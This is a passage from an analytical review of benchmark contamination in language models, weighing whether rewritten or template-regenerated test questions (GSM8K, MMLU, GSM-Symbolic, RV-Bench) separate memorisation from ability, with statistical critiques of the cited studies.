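| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
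| Application extension | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Analysis extension | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Remember-understand extension | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light edits mostly preserve the clean models' results but do almost nothing about contamination. Replacing words with synonyms raises resistance by less than one point. MPA raises it by 2 to 4 points but changes the clean models' results on nearly a third of the questions. Translation into Chinese lowers fidelity by 24 points with no real gain in resistance.

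When MMLU questions are left unchanged, a mildly contaminated model's results match the clean model's on 88.2 percent of them. For a rewriting strategy, fidelity plus resistance minus 1 gives the minimum match rate, which is 73.5 percent for ITD and 58.7 percent for MPA. The actual rate could be higher, but on every benchmark except RepliQA, no strategy's guaranteed minimum reaches the match rate for unchanged questions.

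Mimicking scores higher than MPA on both metrics, for ARC and MMLU alike, even though it replaces each question with a new one and MPA is supposed to preserve the question's meaning. Apparently, writing a new question about the Moon can disturb the measurement less than keeping a question about the Sun but adding a scene-setting paragraph, rewording several options and adding another. The option MPA adds, that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity, is meant to be wrong but is true, because sunlight evaporates water and leaves the salt behind.

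### What "no significant improvement" means

Sun and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that no meaning-preserving strategy significantly improves resistance over the unmodified benchmark "across all benchmarks". They tested whether each strategy's improvement was larger than chance variation among the ten models would explain, using a 5 percent threshold, and counted a strategy as a success only if it passed on all five benchmarks. ITD and MPA passed on some of them, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA. ITD's average resistance was higher than that of the unmodified benchmark on all five, under both recipes, but on at least one of them the difference was too small or too inconsistent to be significant.

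A lenient reading is also a problem because the results for the 16 meaning-preserving strategies include 144 separate comparisons. If no rewrite had any effect, about seven would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. A single significant result for a light edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit works.

The results for individual models explain some of the inconsistency. Under intensive contamination, MPA raised average resistance on GSM8K from 0.737 to 0.761, entirely because of Vicuna-7B, whose resistance rose from 0.408 to 0.681. The average difference for the other nine models was almost zero. Vicuna is an older model that solved about a fifth of the problems without contamination and gained 54.7 points from it. Heavy rewriting therefore seems to weaken memorisation when there is a lot of it, but contamination still changed Vicuna's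 result on nearly a third of the rewritten problems.

Another apparent success may be an error in the data. On ARC, synonym replacement seems to raise resistance under intensive contamination from 0.870 to 0.902. About nine-tenths of this rise comes from one model, Yi-1.5-6B, whose resistance on the unmodified questions is given as 0.553. The published figures for mild contamination imply that this model solved roughly 80 percent of ARC before contamination. But its reported gain under intensive contamination is 40.4 points, which would put its score well above 100 percent. Without this model, average resistance is 0.905 on the unmodified questions and 0.909 with synonyms.

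### Why new questions resisted contamination

All four meaning-altering strategies significantly improved resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them. In an earlier version of the abstract, released in March 2025, they wrote that no existing strategy significantly improved resistance across all benchmarks. In the published version, they limit this claim to meaning-preserving strategies. They also write in the paper's text that the remember-understand and application extensions reach a resistance of about 0.97, but in their table the remember-understand and analysis extensions reach that level, and application reaches between 0.93 and 0.95.

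These high scores might only mean that the new questions are easy. The published figures imply that the clean models solved about two-thirds of the original MMLU questions. If they could solve every question that GPT-4o wrote, fidelity would equal their accuracy on the originals, about 0.67, and resistance would be close to 1, because contamination could not improve on a perfect score. The remember-understand extension scored 0.655 on fidelity and 0.971 on resistance. Questions of a sensible difficulty that test somewhat different knowledge could also produce similar scores. The clean models' accuracy on the new questions would easily distinguish the two cases, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

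The new questions can test something different from the originals. For example, one ARC question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. A pupil who knows that an acid and a base form a salt and water can work out the answer. The analysis extension asks how the products of this reaction compare with those of other acid-base neutralisation reactions. To answer it, a pupil must know several reactions and judge what they have in common.

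An MMLU question about morality changes even more. The original describes a person who leaves a hotel iron switched on and a person who abandons their family, and asks whether each did something clearly wrong by ordinary standards. The remember-understand extension asks for the philosophical definition of "moral wrong". The correct answer in GPT-4o's key is that an act is wrong if it violates a universal law, but a human expert chose the option about principles of fairness and justice. Philosophers disagree about this, so it is doubtful that the question has a correct answer.

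### When fidelity falls

Rewrites meant to preserve meaning can also change the correct answer. One TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?", and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA's rewrite adds a passage about democracy in the United States and then asks for the minimum voting age there. The correct answer is now 18, but the answer key is unchanged. If 18 is among the options, the scoring penalises a model that reads the question carefully and rewards a contaminated model that recites the old answer.

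Lower fidelity reflects real damage in cases like this, but in others the models may simply be reacting to a change in the text. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer a question correctly in its original wording and fail on a paraphrase, but that in many other cases they do the reverse. If the paraphrases were just harder, most changes would be from right to wrong. Changes in both directions suggest that the models don't reliably know some of the answers, and such changes lower fidelity even if the benchmark still measures the same thing.

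On GSM8K, back-translation has a fidelity of 0.985, compared with 0.885 for adding a web address and 0.864 for synonyms. Back-translation probably scored so high because many problems came back from Chinese almost word for word. Randomness in how the models generate answers would have lowered fidelity for back-translation too, so this randomness can explain at most 1.5 points of any loss on GSM8K. The added text itself therefore caused most of the 11.5-point fall for the web address.

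### The apparent exception

Translation into Chinese seems to solve the problem only on RepliQA. Its fidelity there is 0.962, and it raises resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966. French does nearly as well. On the other four benchmarks, translating into Chinese changes resistance by less than 1.5 points.

RepLiQA is an unusual choice for this experiment because it tests reading comprehension. *RepLiQA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes invented documents of about 1,000 words, each with five questions whose answers are in the text. The prompt that Sun and colleagues describe contains the question but no document, so a clean model must guess facts about people and places that do not exist.

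The clean models' accuracy was accordingly very low. The paper does not state it, but one can calculate it from three figures that it does report. Let *g* be the share of questions that a model gains through contamination and *l* the share that it loses. Then:

*g* − *l* = rise in accuracy

*g* + *l* = 1 − resistance of the unmodified benchmark

*l* = clean accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers retained)

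Under mild contamination, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose by 0.101, its resistance was 0.871, and it retained half of its correct answers. So *g* + *l* is 0.129, *l* is 0.014, and clean accuracy is 0.028, or 2.8 percent. The same calculation for all ten models gives clean accuracies between 1.1 and 5.4 percent, averaging 3.5 percent.

High fidelity on this benchmark mostly reflects questions that the clean models fail both before and after rewriting. A translation that made every question impossible for them would therefore have a fidelity of about 0.965. The French translation scores 0.965 and the Chinese 0.962. If the clean models solved as many questions in Chinese as in English, then fewer than half of the questions they solved in Chinese were ones they had also solved in English.

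The high resistance does seem to reflect a real effect. The contaminated models had memorised many English answers, and asking in Chinese mostly stopped them from using them. For a set of arbitrary invented facts, translation may be an effective barrier. But clean and contaminated models both fail the translated test almost completely, so the results cannot show that translation preserves a useful measurement.

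### How far the findings extend

Sun and colleagues trained models on the test questions after the models were already finished. A real leak often happens early, when a question appears among trillions of other words and training then continues for months. Memories formed this way may be weaker or easier to disrupt, so a light rewrite could work better than it did here. The researchers also trained the models only on the original questions, but a rewritten benchmark can itself leak once someone publishes it, as *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* notes.

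The ten models are small by current standards, and none is newer than December 2024. Sun and colleagues suggest testing larger frontier models and more complex tasks next. None of the ten is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and on the three multiple-choice benchmarks the models wrote no reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning might make a model depend less on a remembered answer or help it recognise the original question behind the rewrite.

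Later researchers have mostly built on the result without replicating it. *CleanScore* (2026) cites the finding about meaning-preserving strategies and uses new versions of questions, written specifically for an audit, to estimate how much a model benefits from the public version of a benchmark, with a range of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues had instead tried to produce a replacement benchmark.

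*RustMizan* (2026) ran a similar controlled experiment on code, training models on programs with known security flaws and then testing them on both the originals and altered versions. Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score for locating the faulty lines in the originals from 6.3 to 78.7 out of 100. Altering the programs reduced this inflation, but contaminated Qwen models still scored highly on the simpler task of saying whether a program was vulnerable. How well a rewrite works may therefore depend on how much detail the answer requires. Sun and colleagues could not have detected this because their benchmarks mostly had short answers.

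*RePro* (2026) addresses the problem of broken questions more directly. It found that existing rewriting methods still produce invalid problems and wrong answers in mathematics. Its method translates each rewritten problem into formal logic and keeps it only if a computer can prove the answer. On GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, every problem it kept was valid and had a correct answer. However, the method discards good problems when the software fails to find a proof. If those problems tend to be of one kind, the remaining benchmark will test a different mix of skills, even though every question in it is sound.

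## Why does a model that saw the original question still gain on the rewritten one?

A model that trains on a test question learns the wording and also a link between the question's content and the answer. If a rewrite keeps the content, the model can still use much of that link. This would explain why light rewording improved resistance so little in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in reverse in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. To show that developers' filters miss reworded test questions, they trained models on rewrites and tested them on the originals. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", which became "produce 16 eggs each day" in the training version. Llama 2 13B solved 28.7 percent of GSM8K beforehand, 95.3 percent after training on such rewrites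 and 100 percent after training on the originals. Rewording the questions therefore reduced the gain by less than 5 points out of a possible 71.

The same model's MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 80.9 percent after training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options. Gains carried over less between programming languages. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 percent after training on rewritten Python versions, but only to 48.2 percent after training on C versions. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) also found that training on paraphrases inflated scores on the original questions, in models that take images as well as text.

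### What training on a question leaves behind

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to make each next word in the training text more probable. Sentences with similar meanings tend to produce similar activity inside the model, so an adjustment for one sentence also affects its paraphrases. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the training of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They tracked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that combined several facts from the passage.

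Each exposure made the right ending more probable for the copied sentence, the paraphrase and the combined sentence. The copy gained most and the combined sentence least. But when the researchers reworded the passage each time they inserted it, the gap between the copy and the paraphrase almost disappeared. Real leaks often include several wordings of the same text, so what a model remembers from them may be less tied to the original wording than what it remembers in most experiments.

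Some memories stay tied to their wording, at least for a while. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 20 epochs on invented facts in a meaningless format, such as a person's name, an arbitrary symbol and the name of that person's mother. When they asked for these facts in ordinary English, the model answered only 36 percent correctly. They then trained it for one more epoch on half of the facts, using one ordinary wording for each type of fact. Accuracy on the other half rose to 76 percent, and the model could also answer in languages not used in the extra training. With longer training, one fact in one wording produced a similar result.

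Developers routinely train their models further on questions and answers. A rewrite could therefore work on a model soon after a leak and stop working later, even if the developers never trained on the rewritten version.

### An experiment in which only memory can help

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of memory by building a benchmark whose answers no model can work out. The experiment, from September 2026, had five steps:

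1. Singh generated 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Each task leaves one value open. One type of Python task, for example, selects records whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9.
2. Each family has a unique code, and a private register assigns one of the four options to that code. Nothing in the task reveals which one, so a model that has not seen the register can only guess.
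3. Software ran all four options on hidden data. Singh kept a family only if exactly one option always gave the right output and every other option failed at least a quarter of the checks.
4. Singh trained two copies of each model. One copy saw the register entries for half of the families, and the other copy saw the entries for the other half. Each entry appeared 64 times, in two formats.
5. Both copies answered every task. The effect of exposure is the difference in accuracy between the copy that had seen a family's entry and the copy that had not.

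Both results come from the same task, so the gain cannot be due to the exposed questions being easier. Singh tested each family in three versions: the exact task, a paraphrase, and a structural change that renamed the database tables and columns or the data fields. The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each original model and each trained copy answered every task 16 times, for a total of 589,824 generations.

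| Model and language | Gain on exact task | Gain on paraphrase | Gain after structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The gains are in percentage points, and each is larger than chance variation in the choice of tasks would explain. Without exposure, the models scored almost exactly 25 percent, as expected from guessing. Paraphrasing removed essentially none of the advantage from exposure. The structural change removed about half of it for Gemma on SQL and 61 percent for Mistral on Python, but none in the other two cases.

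The paraphrase result is unsurprising because the code and the four options stay the same in every version, so a model that has linked the code to an option needs nothing else to answer. Ordinary questions have no such code, although an unusual name or a particular set of numbers might serve the same purpose. The structural change is more informative because in two cases it removed much of the advantage, even though the code and options were still there. The memory must therefore have depended partly on the surrounding text.

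We can infer little about real leaks from the size of the gains. Singh trained small add-on modules, called adapters, and ran them at 0.28 to 0.44 of full strength. The two largest gains came from the two highest settings. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the results do not show how much the gains would vary between training runs. More fundamentally, a clean model can only guess, so the benchmark measures no ability that a rewrite could preserve or damage. The experiment therefore shows that exposure causes a gain and that the gain can survive rewriting, but not how memory and ability combine on a question that the model might have solved anyway.

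### How much carries over on ordinary benchmarks

Before testing a method for correcting contaminated models, Chai and colleagues measured how such models behave without correction. They trained three models on general data mixed with leaked questions from real benchmarks, each appearing three times, and compared each model with a clean version. The contaminated LLaMA-3 scored 0.981 on paraphrases of leaked TruthfulQA questions, while the clean version scored 0.467. It also scored 0.928 on TruthfulQA questions it had never seen in any form, compared with 0.452 for the clean version.

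This table gives the gain over the clean model in percentage points:

| Benchmark and model | Leaked questions | Paraphrases | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA-3 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 68.9 | 72.2 | 59.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 31.3 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 44.1 | 44.1 | 6.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 7.1 |

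At least 85 percent of the gain survived paraphrasing in every case. *CleanScore* found a somewhat smaller share on GSM8K, with four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 100 of 200 test problems. Because the extra training tended to make the models worse at arithmetic, they compared the change on the leaked problems with the change on the other 100. On average, the leak added 25 points on the original wording and 19 on paraphrases that kept the same numbers, so 76 percent of the gain survived, with an uncertainty range of 50 to 113 percent.

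The gains varied a lot between models. SmolLM2 gained 12.5 points on the originals but only 4 on the paraphrases, while StableLM gained 18.0 on the originals and 21.3 on the paraphrases. Comparing StableLM's scores on the two versions would not have revealed its contamination.

On multiple-choice questions, the model may mainly remember the answer's text. In a separate experiment, *CleanScore* trained StableLM on ARC questions, each followed by the text of the correct option. The model gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on versions that reworded the question but kept the options. Rewording the options too cut the gain to about 20 points, averaged over four training runs.

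The form of the leak also affects whether the model gains from it. In an earlier attempt, the training text listed all four options after each ARC question and then gave the letter of the correct one. The test, however, took the model's answer to be the option whose text it assigned the highest probability after the question. The training had taught the model to favour the first option in the list, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points.

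In all these experiments, the researchers planted the leak at the end of training, but earlier leaks can fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions at an earlier stage and then continued training on a large amount of other text. A statistically significant effect remained for questions that had appeared 144 times, but not for those that had appeared 12 or 36 times. An effect also remained for the least repeated questions, but the researchers suspect that this reflects differences between the groups of questions. A small early leak may leave less for a rewrite to remove. However, Chang and colleagues found that models forget what they learned from exact copies faster than what they learned from varied wordings, so what remains could be the part that rewording affects least.

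### Gains on questions the model never saw

Chai and colleagues' results for unseen questions cannot come from remembered answers, because those questions were not in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues, who studied this kind of gain in more detail, found that Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates of 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, besides the duplicates of every MBPP problem. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem with the same solution qualifies. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

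They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on mystery stories, the model initially solved 66.0 percent. After training on semantic duplicates, it solved 86 to 88 percent of both halves, a gain of up to 22 points even on problems with no duplicate in the training set. Training on exact copies did not raise scores more. Training on texts that resembled the problems but were not duplicates barely changed the score, so familiarity with the subject does not explain the gain. On TrueDetective, another set of mystery problems, the model's score stayed at about 28 percent.

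Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions improves results on its other questions but not on related benchmarks. Because the gain on MuSR was the same for both halves, the model probably learned a way of solving MuSR problems rather than particular answers. It had trained on worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and these may have taught it a method that suits MuSR's stories.

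The evidence that such gains do not reach related benchmarks is weaker. Random guessing on TrueDetective gives about 24 percent, so that test may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but they also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

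In a more realistic test, the researchers used the duplication rate they had estimated from Olmo 3's data, about 4 training examples in 10,000 for each test question. After ten epochs, three contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than their clean counterparts. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The total share of duplicates was also fairly high, at 5 percent of the training data, because half of the benchmark had duplicates at once.

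Gains seem to spread further when a benchmark's questions have more in common. TruthfulQA questions are often built around popular misconceptions, and a model that learns to avoid these can improve on all such questions. MMLU covers dozens of unrelated subjects, so learning the answer to a chemistry question does little to help with one about law. This may be why leaked questions raised scores on unseen ones by 31 to 59 points on TruthfulQA but by only 7 to 12 on MMLU.

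### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

These results suggest that a rewrite mild enough to preserve a question's content also preserves much of the advantage a model gets from having seen the original. Removing that advantage requires changing the content, which may also change what the benchmark measures.

The first half of the dilemma would always hold for a model that never failed to recognise when two questions ask the same thing, because it could apply a memorised answer to every faithful rewrite, however different the words. Actual models sometimes miss the equivalence, which is why SmolLM2 lost most of its advantage on paraphrases and why translation into Chinese blocked most of the memorised answers on RepliQA. If newer models are better at recognising equivalent questions, rewording should become less useful. A larger share of the gain did survive in Chai and colleagues' models than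 in the smaller ones that *CleanScore* used, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is at most a hint.

Even an ideal reader might process a leaked question differently from a new one. *A Narrowing Geometry in Contaminated Reasoning*, by Xie, Cao and colleagues, reports a statistical signal in a model's internal activity that is about the same for leaked and clean questions before contamination but differs between them afterwards. The paper also reports that contamination concentrates the model's computation in fewer dimensions. Someone who can change only the text of a question cannot use this difference, but someone with access to the model might.

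The second half of the dilemma does not always hold, because some details of a question can change without changing what it tests. For example, changing the 2 bolts in the robe problem to 8 makes the memorised answer useless but keeps the calculation. But changing the answer to a factual question, such as "What is the capital of France?", means asking about a different fact. Rewriting should therefore work better on benchmarks of reasoning than on benchmarks of knowledge.

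Changing the numbers doesn't remove the gains from shallow generalisation, though. A model that has learned from leaked problems how GSM8K questions usually work will keep that advantage. If the benchmark is meant to measure grade-school arithmetic reasoning in general, a gain that appears only on GSM8K-style problems still inflates the score.

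## When scores fall on regenerated questions, is the cause memorisation or harder questions?

Template-based regeneration uses a program to make new versions of a question, and can produce thousands of versions of an arithmetic problem by changing its numbers. It is used both to defend against contamination and to look for it. Researchers compare a model's score on the original questions with its score on the new versions. They often take a lower score on the new versions as a sign that the model had memorised the originals, but this inference is sound only if the new versions are no harder.

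### Turning a question into a template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple, illustrate the method with a GSM8K problem about toys. A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube therefore holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. To make a template, an annotator replaces the names and numbers with variables and gives each number a range:

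| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

The annotator also writes the conditions that the values must meet. In this problem, the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. A program then draws values that meet the conditions, inserts them into the text and calculates the answer. In one version, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, so the answer is 90. Conditions differ between problems, and a template for the robe problem, for instance, would allow only even numbers of blue bolts.

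Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten versions of each template by hand. After the experiment, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks catch broken questions, but not valid ones that are slightly harder. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) noticed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the toy template can never produce the original problem, because its ranges exclude both the original total and the original answer.

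### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on every set and on the 100 originals. For 21 of the models, the original score was above the centre of the distribution of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Gemma2-9b, for example, solved 87 percent of the originals and an average of 79.1 percent of the new versions. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9 percent.

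GSM-Symbolic suggests contamination as one explanation for the falls. Its broader hypothesis is that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. As evidence, it reports that scores stayed close to the original when only the names were changed, and fell further when the numbers were changed. But this comparison cannot separate memorisation from difficulty, because changing the numbers alters both the answer and the arithmetic, while changing the names alters neither.

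### What a fall in the score is made of

A contaminated model's advantage on a set of questions is its score minus the clean model's score on the same questions. With that definition, one can split the fall from the original questions to the new versions into three parts:

Fall = (advantage on originals − advantage on new versions) + extra difficulty + sampling noise

The extra difficulty is the clean model's own fall. Here is an invented example without noise:

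| | Originals | New versions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Contaminated model | 85 | 70 | 15 |

The contaminated model's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 6, so lost memorisation accounts for 9 points of its 15-point fall and harder questions for the other 6. The size of the fall alone isn't enough to work out this split or the remaining advantage. In this example, the new score is still 6 points too high, which shallow generalisation could explain.

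### How much of the fall could be noise?

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 88 of the originals. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 93 percent, which includes the model's average of 82.1 percent on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 new scores differed significantly from the original score, treating the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the test should allow for error in both. When they did this, only 4 of the 25 models showed a significant difference. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did better.

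In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school problem should solve every version of it or none, so variation between versions is evidence against reasoning. This seems too strict, because a solver can understand a problem and still make a mistake. Given the problem about Valeria's toys, the Mistral model first added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. Only its second mistake, subtracting in the wrong order and then answering that the problem must contain an error, is clearly a failure of reasoning.

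Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models. Their results suggest that two of the four significant differences come from a copying error. In the 2024 results, five base models each have the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned version. In the rerun, the tuned models scored within 5 points of those averages, but four of the five base models differed from them by about 18 points or more. Gemma-7b's score fell from 50.0 to 25.6 percent in the 2024 results, but only from 48.0 to 47.7 in the rerun. Llama3-8b's score rose from 61.0 to 74.6 percent in the 2024 results, but fell from 55.0 to 47.4 in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to changes in the model files, but a copying error seems more likely for these pairs.

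Their significance test pairs each original with its own 50 versions. This matters because some templates are much harder than others, and a test that ignores the pairing mixes those differences into the noise. For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + β × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

The baseline accounts for the template's difficulty, so β measures only the effect of regenerating the question. The uncertainty in β was estimated by refitting the equation to 2,000 random samples of 100 templates, drawn with replacement.

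Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average score across all 20 fell by 5.3 points. Only 8 of the changes were significant at the 5 percent level. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's fall from 60.0 to 39.7 percent was still significant.

The other falls may still be real, because with 100 originals the test can't reliably detect falls smaller than about 7 points. A fall of 6.9 points passed the test for one model, while a fall of 7.1 failed it for another. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to contain easy numbers, nearly every model's score would fall on the regenerated questions. Chance could therefore still explain why 19 of the 20 scores fell.

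Generating more versions would not help much. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which uses 100 templates with 20 versions each, splits the variance of a model's accuracy from template to template into two terms:

Variance = variance between templates + (average variance within a template) / (versions per template)

With 20 versions of each template, differences between templates already make up 93 percent of the total variance. Each score has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates. Pairing scores by template removes most of these differences from a comparison, but each template still has only one original question. That alone leaves a standard error of about 2.5 points in the fall, estimated from the published figures, so falls of less than 5 points remain hard to tell from zero.

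### How much comes from larger numbers?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to the originals, but widened the ranges slightly so that each template could yield enough versions. They considered this harmless because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. When they checked the equations that the tuned Gemma2-9b wrote out, 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. But errors accumulate over several steps. If a problem has four independent steps, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7 percent at the first rate and 93.4 percent at the second. That gap is more than 2 points, while the model's entire fall in the rerun was 3.4 points.

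Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions do contain larger numbers. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the new versions than in the originals. To measure the effect on each question, they defined its number load, γ, as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as numerals in its text:

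γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The original toy problem contains the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its γ is 5.1. Valeria's version contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, so its γ is 7.4. For Phi-2, each additional unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so an increase this large would cut the odds by almost half.

They then added γ to the equation to see whether regeneration still had an effect among questions with the same number load. The table shows the eight models whose score drops were statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests. An odds ratio of 0.5 means regenerating a question halves the odds of a correct answer.

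| Model | Originals | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for γ | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-7b, tuned | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
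| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |

Four of the eight falls remain statistically significant, but again only Phi-2's does after correction for multiple tests. The odds ratios are more informative than this count. Larger numbers in the regenerated questions seem to explain a good part of Phi-3.5-mini's fall. Gemma-2b's odds ratio hardly changed, and its result lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

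Phi-2's fall probably isn't due to memorisation either. In another test, the researchers asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, then ran the program to get the answer. Phi-2 then solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the new versions. If it had been relying on memorised answers, writing programs would probably have lowered its score on the originals, but that score rose slightly. Weak arithmetic is a more natural explanation, although Phi-2 also left many answers blank under the standard prompt.

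Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral are the best remaining candidates for memorisation. The drops in their scores depend little on the size of the numbers, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for them except patterns learned in training. But the drops were no longer significant when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so they may partly reflect sensitivity to format.

The re-evaluation is limited to 20 open models from 2024 or earlier, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The number load is also a crude measure of difficulty, since it ignores fractions, carrying and the size of intermediate results. Controlling for it may therefore not account for all of the extra difficulty.

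### Matching the numbers and finding a clean control

Template writers can avoid larger numbers from the start instead of correcting for them afterwards. Ivanova and colleagues proposed ranges for the toy problem that include the original values, such as a total between 10 and 100. They measured how often two models correctly add numbers of various lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three steps of the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6 percent with their ranges and 82.1 percent with the published ones. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's published fall of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For the tuned Llama-3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

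Matching regenerated questions to the originals by keeping the numbers in a narrow range limits how many versions are possible. If the robe problem can use only even numbers of bolts of blue fibre, up to 10, it has five versions, including the original. Fifty versions would require amounts of up to 100 bolts.

The difference between Phi and Llama also shows why a clean control should be the same model before contamination. Larger numbers may lower a different model's score by much more or much less, which would give the wrong estimate of the extra difficulty. Researchers could measure every value in the invented table above by deliberately contaminating a clean model, as Sun and colleagues did to test rewriting strategies. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Długosz and colleagues had such a control or knew which of their models had seen GSM8K. When GSM8K is compared with newly written problems,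 such as the GSM1k set, it is again uncertain whether the two sets are equally difficult.

### Generators for harder questions

*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied regeneration to harder mathematics. Its benchmark, RV-Bench, has 230 small programs that each draw random values, calculate the answer and write out the question. Half are based on MATH and half on programming exercises from the website LeetCode, reworded as mathematics problems. Each program produced five versions of its question, 1,150 in total.

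All 33 models in Hong and colleagues' results did worse on the new versions, by about 4 to 18 points. On the MATH questions, the reasoning model o3-mini fell from 97.4 to 92.5 percent and GPT-4o from 83.5 to 76.7. The researchers see the falls as evidence that existing benchmarks are unreliable, and name contamination as one possible reason.

To control for difficulty, they adjusted the numbers and concepts in each program by hand, and they report that the models did not make significantly more calculation errors on the new versions. But one of their examples casts doubt on the adjustment. The original problem has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is the fraction 5/13, or 0.38. The program draws both shorter sides at random from 5 to 30. Fewer than 4 percent of the possible pairs give a whole number for the longest side, so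 nearly every new version requires an awkward square root.

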